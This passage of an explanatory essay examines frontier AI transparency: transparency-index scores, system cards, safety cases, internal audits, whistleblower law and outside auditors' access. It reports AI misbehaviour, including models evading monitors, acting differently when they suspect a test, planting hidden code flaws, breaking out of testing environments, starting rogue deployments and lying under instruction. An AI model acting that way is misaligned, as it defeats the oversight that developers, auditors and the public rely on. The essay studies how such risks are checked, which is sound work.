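In the latest version, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and the tests used to assess them, and 36 concern its distribution and use. One indicator covers the size of the training data, and another covers whether outsiders have the code and prompts needed to repeat the company's risk tests.

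| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Where the information came from | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers collected public material | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Same 100 | Companies submitted reports | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Revised 100 | 7 companies submitted reports; researchers compiled the other 6 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) reports an average score of 40.69, which its abstract rounds down to 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The large frontier developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one.

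It would be easy to read the fall from 58 to 41 as companies suddenly going quiet, but much of it has other causes. The 2025 edition added Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney, which averaged 21.5. Without them the average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half the drop. (The split is only rough, because five of the companies scored in 2024 were no longer in the index.)

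According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers also made the test harder by adding new topics and tightening several indicators so that a vague disclosure would no longer earn the point. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures willingness to complete a long report.

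Even so, some of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it didn't. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while Amazon lost only 2. A stricter test may explain Amazon's loss, but it doesn't easily explain why Mistral lost so many more points.

The index counts disclosures but does not audit them. IBM's score of 95 means it has published a great deal, but some of it could still be wrong. The most useful indicators for checking are those on repeating tests, and companies did poorly on them. They often published too little about their methods for outsiders to reproduce the results, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. That weakens even scores on tests with public questions, such as Astra's on HealthBench.

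### Why open weights don't settle the matter

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download and run it. This lets outsiders check more than any card could. They can run as many tests as their budget allows, remove the safeguards, inspect the model's internals, and be sure that nobody has swapped the model for another version.

However, the weights do not include a record of how the developer made or tested the model. A researcher who downloads them cannot find out from them which books the developer trained the model on, what it paid the people who labelled the data, or how many unfavourable test results it discarded.

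The index scores support this. The five open-weight developers averaged about 50 in 2025 and the eight closed ones about 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for the whole difference. The other three open-weight developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30. A hospital choosing between two downloadable models could test both on its own cases and might still not learn whether either developer had trained on patients' records.

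### Late cards, changed cards and what outsiders did

Developers sometimes release a model before its card, or without one. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available as an experimental model in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking safety commitments it had made at an international summit in Seoul. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. Owain Evans, who studies AI safety, reported that after training on insecure code, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers more often than the older GPT-4o did after similar training. Public access to the model made this test possible, but a result about a retrained model is a poor substitute for the developer's own tests of the original.

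It can be hard to tell whether a card is late. Google showed Gemini 4 Argon to a small group of cybersecurity partners on 30 September 2026, as Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, gives 13 October as the date for Argon. If release begins with the first outside users, the card may have come almost two weeks late. But the list gives a single "published or updated" date for each card, so 13 October could be the date of a revision.

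Gemini 4 Carbon is a similar case. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 28 October as Google's strongest, but the list still had no entry for it on 23 November. Google may have published a report separately, as it did with the long safety report on Argon, but a customer who relied on the list would not have found it.

Cards also change after publication. The day after Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, it removed a quotation that had come from a different model. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic's and OpenAI's change logs are useful, but they don't always preserve what was replaced, so anyone who wants to compare versions has to have saved a copy. OpenAI's entry on the HealthBench correction omits the old scores, and another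 entry records that the company removed a chart "to reduce confusion".

The best argument for long cards is that they can reveal things no outside test would find. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed that it had made the model less effective at helping people build frontier AI systems, and that users would not see this safeguard at work. Without the card, someone who got a poor answer about training infrastructure would probably have blamed the model's ability. A reader, Jonathon Ready, found the passage in the 319-page card, and Willison publicised it. Within two days of publication, Anthropic was using the change log in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 to describe that passage as covering the "initial version" of the safeguard.

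That took one attentive reader and a blog that drew attention to him. Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many system cards, now concentrates on what is new in each. This is a sensible way to get through them, but a weakness that a company repeats from card to card may get less attention each time.

### The reasons for withholding detail

Developers give competition, security and misuse as reasons for leaving information out. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the model's size, hardware, training data and training method.

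The competitive argument is convincing for a training method that a rival could copy, but much less so for the number of times a company ran a safety test or the number of tasks it excluded from one, because a rival would learn very little from either. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the index and stay in business, though IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may reward openness more than consumers do. Developers may also withhold details of their training data because a list of sources could help someone sue them for copyright infringement. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. This motive is understandable, but withholding the list protects the company from people with a possible claim against it, and the public has no particular reason to defer to that interest.

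Security justifies withholding some details for a time. If a developer finds a way to evade its own monitoring, publishing the steps before fixing the flaw would help attackers. The developer can still disclose that the weakness exists, as OpenAI did when it reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors if instructed to. Once the developer has fixed the flaw, most of the reason for secrecy is gone.

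The risk of misuse is the strongest of these reasons, most clearly in biology. Only a small group should see the best plans that expert teams produced with Mythos 5.2. But Anthropic wouldn't help anyone make a weapon by stating how it chose the teams, whether the same graders assessed both models, and what result would have crossed the threshold.

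## Safety cases and risk reports, and who inside the company reads them

Anthropic's staff presumably know how the company chose its biology teams and what result would have crossed the threshold, but the public does not. Inside a company, details like these belong in a safety case or a risk report, where staff argue that a model is safe enough to train further, use or release. Such a document can be much more complete than a public card, but it improves a decision only if someone reads it critically beforehand and can act on what they find.

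### How a safety case is built

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power used safety cases long before AI developers did. Feakins, Habli and Morgan still call the debate about using them for frontier AI "nascent" in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), AI developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and a safety case is one way to do it.

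A safety case starts from a claim, such as "this model is safe for staff to use". The developer then presents evidence, which is what it has measured or observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim. The argument also depends on assumptions, which are the other things that must be true for it to work.

The developer must first decide what the claim covers. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) describes how safety engineers draw a boundary around the parts of the world they count as the system, usually the parts they control, and then state the conditions in which it will operate. They miss risks they are responsible for if the boundary is too narrow, and have to answer for risks they cannot control if it is too wide.

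Suppose a company wants 200 of its programmers to try a new model before any customer does. Its main worry is that the model might slip a hidden flaw into the company's own software. The programmers expect to accept 20,000 changes from the model over three months. The safety case might look like this:

- Claim: during the three-month trial, the model is very unlikely to get a hidden flaw into the company's software.
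  - Sub-claim 1: the model hardly ever tries.
    - Evidence: it had the chance to plant a flaw in 3,000 test tasks and never did.
    - Assumption: it behaves in real work as it does in tests.
  - Sub-claim 2: if it tries, a reviewer will usually notice.
    - Evidence: reviewers found 92 of 100 flaws that colleagues had planted.
    - Assumption: the model's flaws would be no harder to spot than the colleagues' flaws.
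    - Assumption: a person reviews every change.

The argument is that a flaw gets in only if the model tries and the reviewer misses it, so the two rates can be multiplied. This looks reassuring until someone does the multiplication. A model that never misbehaved in 3,000 tests could still have a true rate of up to about 0.1% (at 95% confidence). At that rate it would make 20 attempts in 20,000 changes, and reviewers who miss 8% of flaws would let through

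20,000 × 0.001 × 0.08 = 1.6

flaws on average, which means about an 80% chance of at least one. The true rate may be far lower, but the evidence doesn't show that it is, so the company is not entitled to the words "very unlikely". To bring the average down to 0.05 it would need about 96,000 clean tests. Or it could shrink the trial to 600 changes, which would bring the average to 0.048 with the evidence it already has.

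Wrong assumptions could matter more than errors in the arithmetic. If the model hides flaws better than the colleagues did and reviewers catch only half, the same 20 attempts would leave 10 flaws in the software. The model might also behave well because it suspects a test, as Astra showed signs of doing in 9.6% of OpenAI's cases. According to Long, safety engineers usually concentrate on harm from intended use and set aside adversaries, which is a problem when the system itself may be the adversary. But some of the assumptions are easy to check. Someone who doesn't understand neural networks can still ask whether a person really reviews every change.

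### What went wrong with the Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. All fourteen people on board died. Fuel had most probably leaked onto a very hot pipe, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

The Nimrod had a safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up between 2001 and 2005. The Nimrod Review (2009), by Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister whom the government appointed to investigate, concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss of the aircraft. The people who worked on the safety case had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, so they treated the job as paperwork. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and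 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the work.

The air force was already flying the Nimrod, and nobody involved seems to have expected the safety case to ground it, so its writers had little reason to look for evidence against their conclusion. The equivalent in the worked example would be starting from the date of the staff trial and looking for tests until the tree appeared to support that date.

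AI developers have no record of thirty years of safe flying to point to, but release dates can put pressure on their safety work. When OpenAI employees raised concerns, executives told them that tests had to move as fast as possible so that models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026). Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks safety cases would probably fail under this sort of pressure. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on unprincipled judgement and companies would carry on as before "with a stamp of approval".

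A defender of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod safety case needed a critic from outside the project. If that critic had to look for the weakest branch of the argument, write down the objection and receive a written answer, the people deciding could read both sides. An auditor could later check whether the objection came before the approval and whether anyone dealt with it.

The reply is a good one, but the Nimrod project did have an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, which supported the sign-off without having properly read BAE Systems' reports. Naming an independent reviewer therefore achieves little unless the reviewer has to produce something that shows they did the work, such as a written dissent. Written dissents could also become a ritual, with reviewers raising small objections that are easy to answer. The best sign that they haven't is a record of runs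 or releases that the company changed or delayed after a dissent. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter and easier to understand, and proposed calling them "risk cases".

Written dissent doesn't solve Westover's deeper problem, because an opponent can't supply science that doesn't exist. But an opponent can show that the evidence for a claim is weak, as in the worked example, and stop the company from presenting a guess as something it has demonstrated.

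### What the three companies write

OpenAI's early guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), include this kind of challenge. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well.) The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

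The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how OpenAI reviews a safety case for a training run. Once the safety case is ready, a member of another team writes a dissent report, which identifies flaws in the argument and gives a separate assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is personally accountable for the safety case. If a new problem, such as a security vulnerability, could invalidate the argument, the company has to activate a plan for pausing every affected run. OpenAI was still putting all this into practice when it published the guidelines.

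The veto now lets a single reviewer stop a training run. This is a change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, under which an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice. But all the listed reviewers are executives, and two of the three posts are on the research side, which presumably wants the run to go ahead.

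Several vetoes also add little protection if everyone reads the same summary. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of spotting a fatal flaw. If they work independently through the full safety case, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three rely on one briefing note, that chance could stay close to 50%.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, extends the company's reviews beyond training. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. OpenAI regards the move to staff use as a large change in risk, because the model can then reach the company's source code and internal messages. The Safety Advisory Group may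 check the decision at each stage but is not required to.

To comply with European and Californian law, OpenAI also keeps a written justification of why it considers a model's risks acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) requires the justification to include the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. These conditions serve much the same purpose as the assumptions in a safety case, and an auditor should read them first. OpenAI records the results of its risk assessment in a model report and publishes details in the system card or elsewhere. Every six months it considers whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a stronger model within a month.

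Anthropic writes risk reports and, in the February 2026 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, committed to publishing one every three to six months, with some redactions. Each report is supposed to explain how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards relate to one another, and to judge the overall risk. In some circumstances Anthropic must also appoint outside reviewers, give them a full or minimally redacted copy, and let them review its reasoning publicly. The 2024 version of the policy left the decision to deploy a model to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. Before deploying it, they had to share their reasons, and any feedback from inside or outside the company, with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of Anthropic's directors.

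A reviewer with the full text can write a redaction summary. Suppose the company in the worked example published its tree but blacked out the number of changes and the share of flaws that reviewers missed. The public couldn't tell whether the average number of hidden flaws was 1.6 or 0.05. The reviewer could say that the missing figures undermined the conclusion without revealing them.

Even the full text is only the company's account of its evidence. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025), METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to detailed assumptions and directly inspected little of the sensitive evidence behind them. A reviewer who sees so little of the evidence can find a bad inference but would have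 difficulty finding a false figure.

Google DeepMind uses safety cases more selectively. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it prepares one when a model reaches a "critical capability level", meaning an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. A corporate governance body must find the case adequate before the model's general release. The company also extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Earlier versions named the committees that might be involved, all internal, such as the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council.

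| Document | Who writes it | Who approves it | Who can see the full text | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety case for a training run | The training team; another team writes the dissent | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Those leaders, the board's safety committee and auditors | Findings of investigations into serious incidents |
| OpenAI's justification for a release | Company staff | Leadership, with the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Internal reviewers and the board's safety committee | System card |
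| Anthropic's risk report | Company staff | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2024 rules) | The board, the Trust and sometimes outside reviewers | Redacted report and any outside review |
| Google DeepMind's safety case | Company staff | A corporate governance body | That body | Model card and safety report |

These arrangements are more definite than they used to be. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of the three companies' policies, found that all three only intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties. But each company writes and approves its own documents, so it is important that some readers have no stake in the project.

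### The board

A board has more power than any other internal reader. It can delay a release, fund more safety work or replace the chief executive. But most boards meet only occasionally, and they mainly see what managers choose to send them. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees the leadership's decisions, and the board may reverse them. To use that power, the directors need to know which decisions might need reversing.

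If the company in the worked example told its directors that the model had passed 3,000 tests without attempting sabotage, few would object. A more useful paper for the board would also give the 1.6 figure, name the weakest assumption, and attach the dissent report with the team's answer. A director could understand all this without training in AI. OpenAI's September guidelines give the committee access to the safety cases, but a long technical document is of limited use to someone with an afternoon to prepare.

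OpenAI also has to inform the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is the official provider of its most capable models in the European Union. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the subsidiary's directors oversee the risks of these models for European purposes. They will depend heavily on documents written by people in another company.

### Internal audit

A board can set up an internal audit function to get information that management hasn't selected. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to the board, and ideally they can see anything they ask for. Listed companies and banks have long had them. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking AI developers' organisational controls as a whole, rather than particular models or security systems. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies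 that sign it to assign responsibility for this kind of assurance and report the results to the board or its equivalent, but doesn't specify who does the work.

Gomez and colleagues classify audits by what they examine. Auditors can test the model, for example by checking whether its dangerous-capability tests are valid. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it requires scarce experts and the results go out of date quickly. Auditors can also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls and logging, or the company's governance, including who may approve a release and whether objections reach the right people. Governance audits are cheap and stay current for longer, but they can miss what happens in practice. For example, before its 2017 data breach, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident-handling policies but left a known vulnerability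 unpatched.

In the hypothetical staff trial, a governance auditor would confirm that the right executive had signed the safety case. A systems auditor would sample the 20,000 changes and check whether a person had really reviewed each one in the sample. The second check tests an assumption the whole argument depends on, and a company could do it every week at modest cost.

The paper also considers who should do the auditing. Employees know the company well and can handle secrets without sending them outside, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Auditors who recently designed the controls they are examining have a more serious conflict of interest, so banking regulators recommend a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent, but it may want to sell the company consultancy, and it needs access to sensitive material. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which a chief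 audit executive inside the company brings in specialists. This seems sensible, provided the board, not the chief executive, decides whether that person keeps the job.

Timing is harder because companies commonly audit high-risk areas once a year. The paper puts the interval between major AI releases at roughly 110 days, so about three models could come out between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, up to about half of that interval. Annual audits may be enough for the rules about who approves what, but to check claims about a particular model, auditors would need to start before the developer had finished the safety case.

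### Safety staff outside the project

Safety researchers on other teams can read the technical evidence now, and often only they have both the skill and the access to dispute it. In the worked example, one of them could plant flaws that are harder to find and see how many the reviewers missed. OpenAI's guidelines also call for tamper-proof records of its agents' interactions during training, tests and internal use. While the company investigates a serious incident, employees can apply for the raw transcripts and for samples from the misbehaving model.

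These staff still depend on the company for their jobs, and events at OpenAI in 2026 show how much that can matter. Months before OpenAI's models broke out of their testing environments, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The New York Times reported that the executives ignored them. The employees knew about the problem and had put their concern in writing, but nobody was obliged to answer. A dissent report is meant to prevent this by requiring the training team to respond.

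In October David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, resigned. He blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule, and said that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (The News International, 2026). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Robinson's is only one account, but few people were better placed to know how much time there was to write these reports.

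It is also unclear how separate the safety staff are from product teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists. An outsider can't easily settle the question, but an internal auditor could in a day by asking whom the team's members report to and who sets their pay.

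OpenAI also dismissed three safety employees that autumn, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They also urge OpenAI to keep its promise of embedded outside assessments. The pilot for these assessments looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access OpenAI's chief executive had offered, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

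The letter gives one side of a dispute, and a company is entitled to dismiss people who mishandle confidential material. But whoever was right, some researchers will write milder dissent reports if they can't tell which conversations could get them fired. The most practical request in the letter is for clear written rules on working with outside safety organisations, which would take OpenAI very little effort.

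### Employees with a protected channel

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, legally protects some of these employees. Since January 2026, a frontier developer may not punish covered employees for raising certain concerns, or use a contract or policy to stop them from doing so. They may raise these concerns with the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

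The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Someone who finds a careless safety case would often struggle to show a specific danger on that scale. The second ground may be more useful, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee who can see that a published risk report contradicts the redacted evidence could have a breach to report.

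Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. Each month, the company must update the person who reported a concern on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. If the two OpenAI employees had raised a qualifying concern through such a channel, the directors should have heard of it within about three months, whatever the executives thought of it.

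The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher qualifies, but a programmer in the invented trial who notices that nobody reviews changes on Friday afternoons probably doesn't. An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a supervisor. The Act's list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR, so an employee who took a concern to one of them would have to look for protection elsewhere.

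OpenAI's own policy goes further in that any employee may propose that the company disclose an incident publicly, without having to show a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, according to 日本時事新聞. If people disagree about publishing it, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders, decides.

Anonymity may not last long in a small team either. If only four people saw how easy the planted flaws were and one of them reports it, the managers have only four people to suspect.

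## What outside assessors are given, and what their findings can support

Outside assessors can criticise a company more freely than its staff, because it doesn't employ them. But they can examine only what the company lets them see, which limits what their findings can support.

### The kinds of access

An assessor with black-box access sends a model requests and reads the replies, much as a customer would. A company can also reveal the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access lets the assessor see the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes between request and reply, and perhaps study or alter its weights.

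Documents, logs, training data and conversations with staff provide evidence about what the company did. An assessor with black-box access could test the safeguard that blocked 98% of harmful requests by sending 2,000 requests of her own and calculating the block rate. With white-box access, she could search more efficiently for wordings that get past the safeguard. With either kind of access, she would still need the logs, and probably an engineer to explain them, to find out whether the developer had left out unfavourable runs.

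Before embedded assessments, even well-connected assessors mostly had expanded black-box access. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an API, the interface programmers use to send requests to a model. OpenAI also gave METR its updated answers to a questionnaire and a guide to setting up Codex.

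The timing of an assessor's access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught recent incidents such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, which began much earlier in development. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that as OpenAI trained its o3 model to be more capable, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%. A model can later learn to omit such remarks or phrase them innocently. An assessor who saw only the released version would then find nothing odd, while one who could test the checkpoints (copies that the developer saves during training) might see the remarks appear and vanish.

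### Is black-box access enough?

In 2024 Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued that auditors should have at least black-box access, because it lets them test a model without exposing its inner workings. The same year, a group led by Stephen Casper published *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Both can be right, because a necessary minimum may not be sufficient. In practice, the dispute is over whether a company that grants only black-box access can call the result an audit.

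The access an auditor needs depends on what she wants to find out. To learn whether a program rejects older job applicants more often than younger ones, she mainly needs a lot of its decisions. A hidden aim is harder to find from outside. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an exercise in which researchers trained a model with a concealed objective and asked teams to discover it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, and a team with only API access failed. But the paper also cites a comparison in which lie detectors that used a model's internals did only slightly better than those that didn't.

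Companies resist giving auditors deeper access because it could expose trade secrets and personal data. This concern has some basis, since people have used even ordinary API access to extract training data from models and copy their abilities. It would therefore help to know how much an auditor gains from each additional level of access, and whether less sensitive information would be enough.

### Trading access for questions and computing power

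To measure this, Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated an auditor with a *probe*, a small neural network that learns to audit from examples whose answers the researchers already know. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could make and how many parameters it had, which stood for the auditor's computing power.

| Audit task | Models audited | Queries | Probe's parameters | What helped most |
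|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 | More queries and a larger probe |
| Detect that a developer has swapped an answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 | Access to the model's internals |
| Detect that a chatbot is lying | 4 language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | 100 to 3,000 per model | 1,200 to 30,000 | Access to one internal layer |

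A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. In the fairness task, the probe had to estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained the classifiers to have gaps of many sizes. A larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smaller probes. Seeing inside the classifier reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

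This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, and a black-box auditor can estimate both averages by collecting enough answers. If she compares the averages in 100 yes-or-no answers, half from each group, the standard error is about 0.10 when roughly half the answers are yes. With 10,000 answers, it falls to 0.01.

In the second task, a dishonest developer answered the auditor's question about one case with the model's answer to a very similar case, which the model had decided the other way. A bank could hide a refusal this way. The researchers scored the probe by how often it rated a randomly chosen swapped answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

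A probe that saw only the decisions scored about 0.5, regardless of its size or number of queries. Seeing the model's raw numerical score added 0.08 on average. The internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input 0.05, probably because it still carries traces of the case the model really processed that the later layers have lost. For probes that saw more than the decisions, more queries helped up to about 100 per model. With everything visible, the average score was still only about 0.69, so an auditor who suspects a swap would do better to have the company commit cryptographically to a model beforehand.

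The third task used versions of Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen, all of which have public weights. Each model had to say whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave the wrong answer about a statement it otherwise judged correctly. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instructions.

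Access to one internal layer, the one nearest the output, raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. With 100 transcripts, the probe scored about 0.73 without internal layers and 0.92 with one. With 3,000 transcripts and no layers it scored 0.90, so the extra transcripts made up for most of the missing access. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, it scored 0.98. The scores also varied between models. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, and on Mistral more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

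Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors and companies may be able to bargain, with more data or computing power compensating for less access. The lie detection results partly support this. A company could, for example, reveal one layer's activations and keep the rest of the model private. But access hardly mattered in the fairness task, so there was little to bargain over, and in the swapped-answer task no number of queries made up for seeing only the decisions. The firmer conclusion is that a rule on auditors' access should start from what the auditors are supposed to detect.

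In further tests on lies, a probe with full access and the most data averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie it was trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. On one of these, in which models changed their answer under pressure, the probes for Llama and Mistral scored just 0.49 and 0.47. More data generally made performance on new kinds of lie slightly worse, and more access did the same for some kinds, possibly because the probe had learned the peculiarities of its training examples. An auditor who relied on such a probe to report that a model had not lied could be badly wrong.

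Simulated audits have other limits. The researchers knew the right answers, but an auditor of a real model usually doesn't know which replies are lies. The small classifiers took only five inputs each and learned from synthetic data. The simulated developer always used the same trick, but a real one might also fake some of the internal numbers. The paper's maps of the trade-offs plot the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well every combination performs. However, a better method than these probes could get more out of the same access.

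The experiments also leave out documents, logs and staff. Goyal and colleagues say their framework could cover them, but nobody has yet measured how many queries an interview with an engineer could replace.

### Four levels of assurance

Audits differ so much in what the auditor sees that readers need to know how far they can rely on a particular one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At higher levels, the auditor depends less on the company's word. The statements about the 98% safeguard in the table below are invented.

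| Level | Basis for the conclusions | Feasible yet? | What an auditor might say about the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, and mainly covers a particular system | Yes, as the best of current practice | "The version we received blocked about 98% of our requests." |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company's risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers | "Internal records support the figure, and managers saw the failures before release." |
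| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | No | "We independently checked nearly everything the figure depends on." |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception | No | "The company could not have hidden a result that would change our conclusion." |

The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI. It describes the top two levels as out of reach for technical and organisational reasons, and says companies, governments and philanthropists should fund research and trials. On the technical side, an auditor would need an independent list of every test run, and cryptographic proofs about training still cover only tiny samples of it. On the organisational side, the paper calls for far more auditors, a system for accrediting them and a body to audit them.

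Several of the paper's authors work at AVERI, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which might carry out such audits. That gives those authors an interest in more audits being done, but a scale that shows how little an AAL-1 audit can establish doesn't obviously help an auditor's business.

### One assessor at four companies

METR's first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how they used these models. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy (2026), adds that the engagement covered the risk of losing control of AI systems and that METR prepared a private report for each company.

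METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies "plausibly" had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge. Few outsiders could have supported even this cautious conclusion from system cards, because much of the relevant evidence concerned models and practices that the companies had not made public. METR could also compare the four companies it covered, and Charnock and colleagues cite its finding that some track their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others. An auditor using those records to look for missing test runs would therefore find this easier at some companies than at others.

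METR's report was broad, which limited its depth. METR tested the models through an API and relied partly on what companies and their staff told it. It could ask whether a company's monitors watched every agent, but it would have needed to try evading the monitors to be confident of the answer.

METR had done this on a small scale in March, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. Charnock and colleagues call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The staff member found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about. This shows that an assessor can establish that a flaw exists without seeing everything, but she would need far more access and time to establish that there are no serious flaws.

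### OpenAI's embedded assessments, term by term

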